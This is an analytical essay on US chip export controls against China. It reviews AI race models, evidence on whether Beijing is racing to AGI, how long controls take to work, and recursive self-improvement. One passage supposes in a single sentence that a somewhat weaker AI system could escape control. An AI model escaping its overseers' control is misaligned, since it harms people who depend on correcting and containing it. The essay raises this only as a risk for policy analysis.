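In the example where the danger is a loss of 10, the second bracket is 24 − 10 = 14. Suppose each country also loses 2 a year to accidents and wasted spending if it hurries. Restraint is then stable only if the yearly chance of AGI is below 12.5 per cent. Governments will race if they put that chance at one in three, which means an average wait of three years, but can hold back if they put it at one in thirty.

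But short timelines can also favour restraint. If the harm from the danger is set at 40, the second bracket is −16. Suppose that accelerating now earns a country an extra 2 a year from better products. Restraint is then stable only if the yearly chance of AGI is above 11 per cent. When AGI is near, its prize and its danger both matter more relative to ordinary profits. Expecting AGI soon therefore strengthens the case for racing if the prize is larger than the danger, and the case for restraint if the danger is larger. A government's choice depends on which it believes is larger, and a chip count does not show that.

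One weakness of this version is that h is fixed, so accelerating changes who gets AGI but not when, which seems unlikely in a real race.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for denying China chips in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. On his argument, chip controls are a safety measure because a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down to fix problems when AI becomes dangerous and still win the race. If it were only just ahead of China, it couldn't risk stopping.

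Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a way to put months on the argument. A follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways, through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower soon has fewer new methods to pick up, so it needs longer than six months to catch up. When research speeds are constant, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is

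(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from borrowed methods divided by its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lead lets the leader pause for a year. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, and relied only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months.

Gan then simulated the period from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of a catastrophe was 80 per cent if both countries raced at full speed, and 29 per cent if the leader paused for 12 months to work on safety. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthened its catch-up time to 13.5 months. If the leader still paused for 12 months, the risk fell by only one point, to 28 per cent. If it paused for the full 13.5 months, the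 risk fell to 24 per cent. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the percentages are not forecasts. Most of the benefit came from the pause, and a leader that kept racing would get very little of it.

Halving the rate at which the follower picks up methods did more, allowing a pause of 15 months and lowering the risk to 18 per cent, though halving is also a bigger change than a cut of a quarter. Cutting either the follower's research speed or its borrowing of methods by 10 per cent has about the same effect, adding about 0.6 months. Stopping Chinese labs from copying American methods may therefore partly substitute for stopping them from getting chips.

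The leader can also raise the risk by slowing down at the wrong time. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader capped its own monthly risk, which made its own programme safer but raised the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. Most of the slowdown came late, when AI was already very capable, and the follower caught up.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model whether the leader in a race between two AI companies would ever pause. They think the model might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and when the leader's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. If the risk is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the follower always races, while the leader gets some way ahead of safety knowledge and then pauses until either that knowledge or the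 follower catches up. If the risk is low, neither company ever stops racing.

Suppose profits grow by 40 per cent a year if both companies race, and safety improves at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety would reduce that growth by 20 percentage points, so both companies do better by slowing down only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 20 per cent. A leader that thought the risk was 2 per cent would try to extend its lead. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works only if the government or lab is already quite frightened of what it is building.

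### Does a laggard gamble?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which the follower can also cause a disaster. Two states advance through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build is also the one it understands least. A weaker version is safer, and a state at the third level has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both states lose 1 if there is a disaster. The draft is mostly about knowledge, but a note suggests that computer hardware would have similar effects.

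A numerical example shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose the leader is at the second level and the laggard at the first. In each round, a first-level version has a 14 per cent chance of settling the race, by victory or by disaster. The leader understands this version well, so it has a 13 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster. For the laggard, this is the most advanced version it can build, and it has a 3 per cent chance of winning and an 11 per cent chance of disaster.

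That is an awful bet, but a laggard that waits will almost certainly lose. If knowledge grows too slowly to matter during the race, the laggard waits when enmity is below about 0.77 and gambles when it is higher. At an enmity of 0.9, the race ends in disaster about 43 per cent of the time. If the laggard were level with the leader, both would deploy the version they understood well, and the race would end in disaster about 7 per cent of the time. In that case, chips that brought the laggard level would make everyone much safer, the reverse of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

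Stafford and colleagues don't claim that this always happens. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is so weak that cutting corners would hardly help, the laggard holds off cutting corners, and letting it catch up makes the race more dangerous. A laggard is dangerous when it hates to lose and still has a chance of winning. The draft suggests that in such a case the world might be safer if other countries helped the laggard catch up, or helped the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gave up.

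This means that a moderate restriction on chips could be worse than either no restriction or a very strict one. Chinese models have recently been four to seven months behind American ones, and strict enforcement might add three or four months. The model doesn't measure the gap in months, so it can't show whether that longer lag would make China a frustrated contender or a hopeless one. A belief in short timelines probably makes gambling more likely, though, because a Chinese government that expects AGI in two years can't wait for its own chip industry to grow, as it could if it expected AGI in fifteen.

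There is a little experimental evidence from people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up more than 300 participants, who chose in each round between moving one step safely and one and a half steps unsafely. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, as the gambling argument predicts. But the effect was statistically weak (p = 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another), and the researchers looked for it only after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. There was much clearer evidence that players copied each other. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would move unsafely in the next round. Each player risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt both sides.

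### What decides between the two predictions

The answer depends heavily on who can cause the disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner can, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the risk comes only from the most advanced AI, so a laggard can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. This assumption makes sense if the fear is losing control of an AI more capable than any before it, but much less sense if a somewhat weaker system could also escape control or start a war by misreading radar data. People who think today's models are already close to dangerous should therefore worry more about the laggard than people who think the danger begins with superintelligence.

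Both kinds of model treat enmity as fixed, but chip controls might increase it. In the first example above, doubling the compute gap from 6 to 12 raises the leader's advantage by 39 per cent. If the controls raise enmity by more than that, they do more harm than good. For example, if enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of disaster goes up from 14 to 20 per cent, even though the leader is further ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a related objection to the whole strategy of racing, which is that it makes opponents more likely to race too. The talk that accompanies chip controls may also increase enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Aschenbrenner among the writers who think that whoever gets superintelligence first could take over the world. A rival that believes this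 has good reason to treat second place as a catastrophe, which is what high enmity means.

The models also differ on whether it helps to know a rival's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge increases the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is can't calculate exactly how much safety to give up. Yet Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other during the race, while Armstrong's teams choose only once. Governments can also respond,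 so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide.

In most of these models, safety work only slows a team down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as using compute too. If testing an AI system takes a lot of compute, a lab with few chips has less to spare for it, so extra chips could make the laggard more careful, though it could also just use them to go faster. The models here all assume that both sides want to win, which may not be true of China. None of them includes attacks by a laggard on the leader's data centres, though other RAND models do.

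The most important omission is probably competition between companies in the same country. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide the pace, but in the United States several private labs are racing each other. More competitors usually means more danger. In the example with full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. Han and colleagues found that with more teams in a short race, cutting corners prevails across a wider range of risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed.

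The claim that denying chips to China gives American labs time to be careful is weaker if another American lab constrains the leader more than a Chinese lab does. Suppose the second-placed lab is also American, is 0.1 behind the leader in capability, and has an enmity of 0.3 towards it. Competition with that lab limits the leader to a safety level of 0.33. A Chinese lab that is 0.52 behind, with an enmity of 0.9, would on its own limit the leader to 0.57. Doubling the compute gap with China raises the Chinese lab's limit to 0.80, but the leader's safety level stays at 0.33 because the American rival's limit is still lower.

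## Is China racing to AGI, and did losing access to chips push it to?

The race models assume that both countries want to build AGI first. Several American labs openly want to, but China's aims are less clear. A country can want to lead in AI without caring much about AGI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that in 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It might meet that goal with excellent factory robots and popular apps, without building AGI.

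If Beijing were racing to AGI, it would probably spend a lot of public money on training frontier models and concentrate scarce chips in one or two labs. It would also keep its best methods secret, and its leaders would treat AGI as urgent, at least when they spoke to their own officials. Spending and chip allocation are the best evidence, because leaders can claim urgency without acting on it and outsiders can't easily observe secrecy.

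### Money and chips

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of more than $160 billion for each American company. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), a Chinese lab that says it wants to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

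These are private sums, and a state could make up the difference. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Bank of China's plan to put 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, into AI among the signs of a race. Chan mentions a new $138 billion state venture capital fund with robotics as a key target. Either could pay for a serious AGI programme, but both spread their money over many companies and uses. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke saw no sign of a major state investment in AGI like the Manhattan Project.

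Beijing has also not made a concerted effort to centralise compute, according to Transformer. By the estimates given earlier, Huawei's Horinger data centre has only about 3 per cent of the compute available to Chinese companies. The remote-access rule of November 2026 gave Beijing a good reason to ration compute, since chips rented abroad supplied nearly a third of Chinese companies' AI computing power. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that analysts expect Chinese companies to compete fiercely for domestic compute, whereas a government racing to AGI might have given the remaining chips to its best lab. DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips, and start-ups such as Moonshot may have to rent from their larger rivals. Beijing could still step in, since the rule is only a few weeks old.

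### Secrecy

*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes China as having gone "all in" on open AI. Most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights, and by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A country that treated AI like a nuclear weapons programme would not publish this work, so the openness is some evidence that China is not racing to AGI. But publishing also suits a lab that is six months behind, because it gives away little and gains users who would otherwise pay an American company. The evidence would be much stronger if a Chinese lab took the lead and kept publishing. There are also small signs that China is guarding its AI work, such as official travel advice to AI leaders, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts as evidence of racing.

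Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes public work by Chinese labs that is easy to miss because they don't call it recursive self-improvement, as Americans would. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into training, and that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither presented this as part of a race to AGI. Coding tools are useful whatever a lab thinks about AGI, so a lab could make a lot of progress towards automating AI research without anyone in Beijing having decided to race.

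### What Chinese leaders and executives say

The strongest argument that China is racing to AGI comes from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. It traces official interest in AGI back to the 2017 plan, which listed general AI models and theory among its research aims. An institute for general AI opened in Beijing in 2020, and programmes followed in Shanghai and several provinces. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That September Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Jamestown concludes that Beijing sees no conflict between spreading AI through the economy and reaching AGI, and is pursuing both.

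Some of this evidence is solid. The Beijing institute exists, and the city's 2023 measures on AGI called for pooling compute from several cloud providers. But Xi was talking about AI in general, and the national AI+ plan of August 2025 doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes. Jamestown counts the plan's support for AI agents and large models as support for "applied AGI", but that standard is so broad that most governments with an AI strategy would count as racing to AGI. Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

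China's five-year plan of March 2026 is less ambiguous. It calls for China to "explore pathways" to AGI, and lists this separately from building general-purpose models. Qian takes this to mean that Beijing now has AGI itself in mind. She still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary and the government's 2026 targets are mostly about putting AI to use.

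Many Chinese researchers also describe a different AGI from the American version. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a model that controls a body, predicts the effects of its actions, acts, and learns from the result. The engineer Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session, likewise sees AGI as a machine that can act in the physical and social world. Learning this way is slower than the American approach of having software write better software, because a robot has to practise on physical objects in real time. It also needs factories and robots, which China has in abundance, while the American approach needs chips.

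Qian suggests that the chip shortage helped make this theory attractive. A lab that can't get enough chips has good reason to look for a route to AGI that depends less on them. If so, losing access to chips may have steered Chinese researchers away from the American race, at least for now. But Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are all investing heavily in coding agents, and with more chips they might well settle on the American route.

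A country can race to AGI without a state project, though, as the United States is doing. *Against racing to AGI* quotes a congressional commission's 2024 advice that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI, but most of the American money comes from companies, and the chips are split among rival labs. Chinese companies might race in the same way if they had the means. Wu, who had called AGI a certainty, said in November 2026 that Alibaba might scale back its long-term data centre plans because of the new chip rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

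Chip controls at least partly explain why China's labs aren't racing, though Chan also blames a shortage of capital. They don't explain the government's behaviour well. A government that wanted to race and was short of chips would ration the ones it had and take any others it could get, and Beijing has so far done neither.

### An American story?

Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is racing, and also argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper he wrote with three others, portrays American technology companies as power brokers that used the story to shape policy. The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, draws on that paper.

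Its examples go back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Anthropic and Nvidia both invoke the rivalry to argue for opposite policies on chip controls.

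The examples show that companies gained from the story, but not that they invented it or that it is false. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the literature and found that the framing came largely from state actors and policy commentators who see AI's military uses as vital to national security. The weakest part of the story is the claim that China is racing to AGI specifically, and on that point the Chinese evidence mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh.

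Rendall and colleagues conclude more cautiously, in an October 2026 paper, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They cite the lack of nuclear-style secrecy and how China talks and behaves, at least in public. They add that Washington hasn't raced consistently either, since it loosened its controls to allow H200 sales. That last point is already out of date, because Washington tightened the controls again in November.

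Their main worry is that the story could become self-fulfilling, with China starting to race because it believes the United States already is. There is some anecdotal support for this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai told an American researcher that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is only one conversation, but it describes a plausible way for American rhetoric to change Chinese policy, even if nobody in Beijing believes AGI is near.

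### Did the controls create China's drive for its own chips?

China does have something like a Manhattan Project for chipmaking, and Chan uses that comparison. The effort is much older than the AI chip controls. Of China's two largest contract chipmakers, one dates from the 1990s and the other from 2000. In 2014 the government set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. A year later, its *Made in China 2025* plan aimed for the country to supply 70 per cent of its own core components and materials by 2025. None of this was about AGI, and large language models didn't exist yet.

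Chan says two sets of American measures kicked the effort "into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei and kept EUV machines out of China. The Biden administration then imposed controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. The growth of China's national chip fund roughly fits that account. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, before any of these measures, 204 billion in 2019, and 344 billion in 2024, after all of them. But China's economy about doubled over the same decade, so a round two and a half times as large is a modest acceleration.

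How the money was spent is more telling, because it shifted towards the chipmaking equipment that the controls deny to China. In early 2025 overall investment in Chinese chips dipped slightly, while spending on this equipment jumped by more than 53 per cent, according to The Cipher Brief.

The controls probably had their greatest effect on Chinese buyers. Beijing had wanted domestic chips for years, but before 2023 Nvidia still had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips, because its products were better and developers had built their software around them. One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Huawei's chips adds at least 50 per cent to a project's time and cost, according to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026). Few companies would choose that freely, but once Washington could cut them off at any time, they had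 their own reason to help Huawei fix its software, and the government no longer had to persuade them.

Chinese chipmakers had 41 per cent of the home market in 2025. Market share is a bad measure of whether the controls backfired, though people often cite it as proof that they did. Suppose Chinese companies sell 10 units and foreign ones 90. If the controls cut foreign sales to 14 and Chinese sales don't change, the Chinese share rises from 10 to over 41 per cent. Chinese output has grown, but the share alone can't show by how much, or why.

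It is also hard to know what China would have done without the controls. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent on Western technology indefinitely was never realistic, given its history of industrial policy. He sees the controls as a way to gain time. The evidence suggests that China would have built its own AI chips anyway, but that its AI companies would have been much slower to use them. Lifting the controls would not remove Beijing's wish for its own chips, which came before them.

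### Why Beijing turned Nvidia away

Washington partly lifted its export controls for the H200, and Beijing's response is the best single piece of evidence about its priorities. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that by the time Jensen Huang had won permission to sell the chip, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic ones.

The 600,000 H200s that Beijing was holding up in Hong Kong in November would have taken China from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million H100-equivalents. By the lag formula given earlier, that gain equals ln(3.3/2.7)/2.3 years, or about one month. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the first country to get it would dominate the world, would hardly give up a month to protect Huawei's sales, but one planning for the next fifteen years might, since every H200 a Chinese company buys is an order Huawei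 doesn't get.

Beijing may instead have refused the chips as a bargaining tactic, or because it feared that companies would come to rely on a chip that Washington could take away again. The economist Tan Kong Yam told Kok and colleagues that China had learned it could not depend on the goodwill of American corporate leaders. Avoiding that dependence is a sensible reason to refuse the chips even if Beijing cares a great deal about AGI, as long as it expects a long contest.

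Refusing the H200 also hurt Chinese labs less than it seems, because they could use better chips elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, a White House adviser said that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The November rule is meant to close that route. If Nvidia resumes shipping and Beijing still turns the H200 away in 2027, when its labs have fewer alternatives, it will be much harder to believe that China is in a hurry. If Beijing instead lets the chips in, that would suggest it refused them earlier because its labs could manage without them.

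Chinese state media seem relaxed about being behind. In Tao's Global Times article, the analyst Xiang Ligang said that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", and that China could keep pace or do better at making practical AI affordable. A state newspaper has an interest in playing down the harm from American controls, but this is still an odd message to publish if the leadership thinks that second place means defeat.

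### Would Americans race without China?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the AGI race "is being run between U.S. companies". The history of those companies supports this, and China had little to do with it. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly to stop Google from dominating AI. Researchers alarmed at OpenAI's pace then left to start Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. When ChatGPT took off in late 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot.

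American companies were also spending heavily on AI when they thought China was further behind. Microsoft announced its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres on January 3, 2025, more than two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many Americans that China was close. An American lab that slows down loses customers, researchers and investors to other American labs first. Even if China lost all its AI chips, most of the $650 billion would probably still go on data centres.

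Cheap Chinese models put pressure on American companies' prices, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say they have already led OpenAI and others to change their decisions about releasing open models. Chinese competition may affect the US government more. After R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it proved that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2026, Trump played down calls for an AI slowdown, insisting that the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would continue to do so.

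This matters because American law could solve the problem of rivalry among American companies. Congress could require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to run the same safety tests or wait the same number of months, so that none of them would fall behind the others. It can't impose those rules on a Chinese lab. In 2024, when California considered a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, opponents backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". That argument gets weaker the further behind Chinese labs are, but the companies that use it have a strong incentive to keep saying that China is close.

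## Under which forecasts do tight chip controls make sense?

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article, that American AI strategy depends on three questions: whether China is racing to AGI, whether AI will advance to superintelligence or level off, and whether a rival can easily copy a breakthrough. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when Washington introduced its controls on AI chips, and Tal Feldman is a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the government.

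### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman assume that a superintelligence could improve itself. The alternative is AI whose progress stalls for a long while and whose abilities are uneven, so that it might be superb at coding and poor at judgment. Copying is easy if a rival can catch up by stealing a model's weights, distilling it or training cleverly on older chips. It is hard if the rival would also need the leader's hardware, data and expertise. Two possible answers to each of the three questions make eight worlds:

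| World | AI progress | Copying | China | What they recommend on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as Washington can enforce them, at every layer of the chip supply chain |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Nothing explicit, though they would protect model weights, compute and key talent |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Almost useless if China has its own chips; otherwise a way to buy time |
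| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Nothing explicit |
| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Still valuable for slowing China, if they don't hinder the spread of American AI abroad |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Nothing explicit, though they would keep critical parts of the industry at home |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and harmful in extreme cases |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Nothing explicit |

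They discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing, although the evidence from China mostly suggests that it isn't. An official who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing gets no direct advice on export controls for the other 70 per cent.

They also expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, China would start racing almost at once. If Washington waited until then to ban chip sales, and the ban took two years to work, it would probably be too late. So if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, the case for controls holds even if China isn't racing now, as long as there is a fair chance it would start. If AI levels off and China never races, the framework offers little reason for tight controls, and the case for them would have to rest on other goals, such as keeping chips from China's military.

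Chip controls also affect how easy copying is, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. Chinese labs have recently been only four to seven months behind, which suggests that copying is easy, but they kept up partly by using smuggled and rented chips and by distilling American models. China's ability to catch up may therefore show that the controls leak, rather than that controls are pointless. The case against controls would be much stronger if China were catching up using chips it had made itself.

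Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to plan for the world they think is most likely and then hedge, partly by favouring policies they can reverse. In the short run, a chip ban is easier to reverse than a chip sale, because Washington can lift a ban but can't recall chips that Nvidia has already delivered. Over ten years, the effects of a ban get harder to undo, because Chinese companies that have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips have little reason to switch back.

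### How long a control takes to work

The eight worlds have no dates in them, and dates matter a lot here, because some controls take much longer to work than others.

Limits on remote access can work within days, since a cloud provider only has to close an account. A ban on chip sales takes longer because a lab typically needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. A ban therefore takes one to two and a half years to start affecting new models, and somewhat less time to limit how many copies of existing models a country can run.

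Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to have an effect. EUV machines have been off limits to China since 2019, and by about 2023 their absence was clearly holding back SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. Worse chips then take another year or two to result in worse AI, so the total delay is five or six years. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software fall somewhere in between. The memory restrictions of December 2024 had little effect at first because Chinese firms had stockpiled so much.

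Suppose Washington adopts two new bans at the start of 2027, one on chips and one on equipment. The chip ban starts to hold back Chinese AI in mid-2028 and the equipment ban at the start of 2032. China then has good enough substitutes for both by the start of 2038. (That last date is a guess.) For either ban to affect who gets AGI first, it has to take hold before AGI arrives and before the substitutes do:

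| AGI arrives at the end of | Chip ban | Equipment ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Has been working for six months | Three years too late |
| 2032 | Has been working for four and a half years | Has been working for one year |
| 2040 | Stopped working three years earlier | Stopped working three years earlier |

If AGI arrives in 2040, both bans slow China down for years, but China has its own chip supply by then. The United States might keep some of its lead from the years when the bans worked, though fast followers tend to erode such leads.

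Few officials would be certain of any of these dates. Suppose a ban costs 20 units in lost sales and Chinese retaliation, and is worth 50 if it is working when AGI arrives. It then pays if the chance of that is above 40 per cent. Three officials with different forecasts would disagree about what to ban:

| Chance of AGI in 2028, 2032 and 2040 | Chance the chip ban is working | Chance the equipment ban is working | What the official should ban |
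|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 80% | 20% | Chips |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 80% | 60% | Chips and equipment |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 30% | 20% | Neither |

The official who expects AGI in 2032 wants more controls than the one who expects it in 2028. So expecting AGI sooner isn't always a reason for tighter controls, but it is a reason to prefer ones that act quickly. The longest-lasting controls are worth most to people who expect AGI in roughly five to ten years.

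The example also overstates the value of the chip ban in the 2028 case. A ban on new sales leaves China with all the chips it already has, so six months of effect is worth much less than four and a half years. Somebody who expects AGI in 2028 should care more about remote access and smuggling.

The 2040 case may be worse than the table suggests. Suppose that without the bans, China would not have good substitutes until 2043. Its labs would still depend on American suppliers in 2040, and Washington could threaten to cut them off just as AGI arrived. If the bans lead China to develop substitutes before then, Washington loses that leverage. This is the best argument doves have, and it rests on two forecasts: that AGI is far away, and that the bans speed up Chinese chipmaking by several years. The second is doubtful, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, though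 the controls did give Chinese AI companies a reason to help build it.

### A decisive lead or a gradual step?

In the example, AGI arrives on a particular day and settles the contest. Anthropic and the technology hawks disagree with Jensen Huang and his allies mainly about whether anything like that will happen. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) lists chip sales to China and recursive self-improvement in 2027 as separate debates, but much of the first depends on the second.

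Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) predicts that transformative AI will arrive by 2028. It argues that an advantage in compute produces a growing advantage in algorithms, which grows faster as models take over the research. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

Hawks also use self-improvement to argue that controls are needed for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, without relaxing export controls. The reasoning, according to Rhodium Group, is that the United States can risk slowing its own labs only if something slows China's at the same time.

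Huang gave his answer on the All-In podcast in September 2026. According to *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话，怒斥AI末日论纯属瞎编* (林, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he described recursive self-improvement as a bundle of ordinary engineering methods that some people had given a frightening name. A lab has a model generate training data, rewards it for good answers, lets it learn skills from examples and adjusts only a small set of its weights. Whatever a lab does internally, he said, it still has to test a product before selling it. He also denied that inventing the technology first is what counts, since Maxwell and Ampère were Europeans but America gained the most from their discoveries by putting them to use.

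Huang's first point is true but doesn't settle much, because ordinary methods can compound too. His point about testing doesn't address the hawks' concern about models that a lab uses for its own research, perhaps months before any customer sees them. His argument about use is better, and Anthropic accepts part of it, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. But using AI also takes chips, since a country's compute limits how many copies of a model it can run.

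AI self-improvement becomes runaway only if each gain comes faster than the one before. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double the speed of research. If each further doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the last, the first five doublings take less than three years in total, but if each takes 30 per cent more time, because the easy ideas run out, they take about nine years. Labs would be using AI to build better AI in both cases, but a small head start would quickly become a very large one only in the first.

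The best public evidence covers about one doubling of the rate at which AI improves. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. An effect this large makes self-improvement hard to dismiss, but we can't tell from it whether the next doubling will take more or less time. Croucher adds that public benchmarks had not clearly accelerated by November, and that people still supplied most of the judgment in AI research. METR (2025) had found that experts disagreed about whether automating the research would dramatically speed up progress.

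Croucher expects chips to matter more even if models become more efficient, because automated researchers run on chips. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal similarly argues that countries such as Japan and India might never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself and keeps needing enormous amounts of compute.

A decisive lead also requires the gains to stay with the leader. Take the twelvefold compute gap that Rhodium expects under strict enforcement, which at recent rates of progress means a lag of about 13 months. Suppose self-improvement then doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that methods become nine times as efficient each year instead of three:

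| Who gets the faster progress | Chinese lag after one year | Chinese lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 months | 13 months |
| Both countries | 9 months | 9 months |
| Only the United States | 19 months | 24 months |

Chip controls alone would therefore give the United States a lead of about 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. For a 24-month lead, American labs would need two years of self-improvement that Chinese labs couldn't match. If both sides speed up equally, China's lag gets shorter in months, although labs make more progress in each month.

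Chinese labs will probably pursue self-improving AI too. The Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). If the idea is that plain, American labs can't expect to keep it secret, and a lead that depends on secret methods looks less secure. Their advantage would have to come from having more chips to run it on, which supports the hawks' view of chips.

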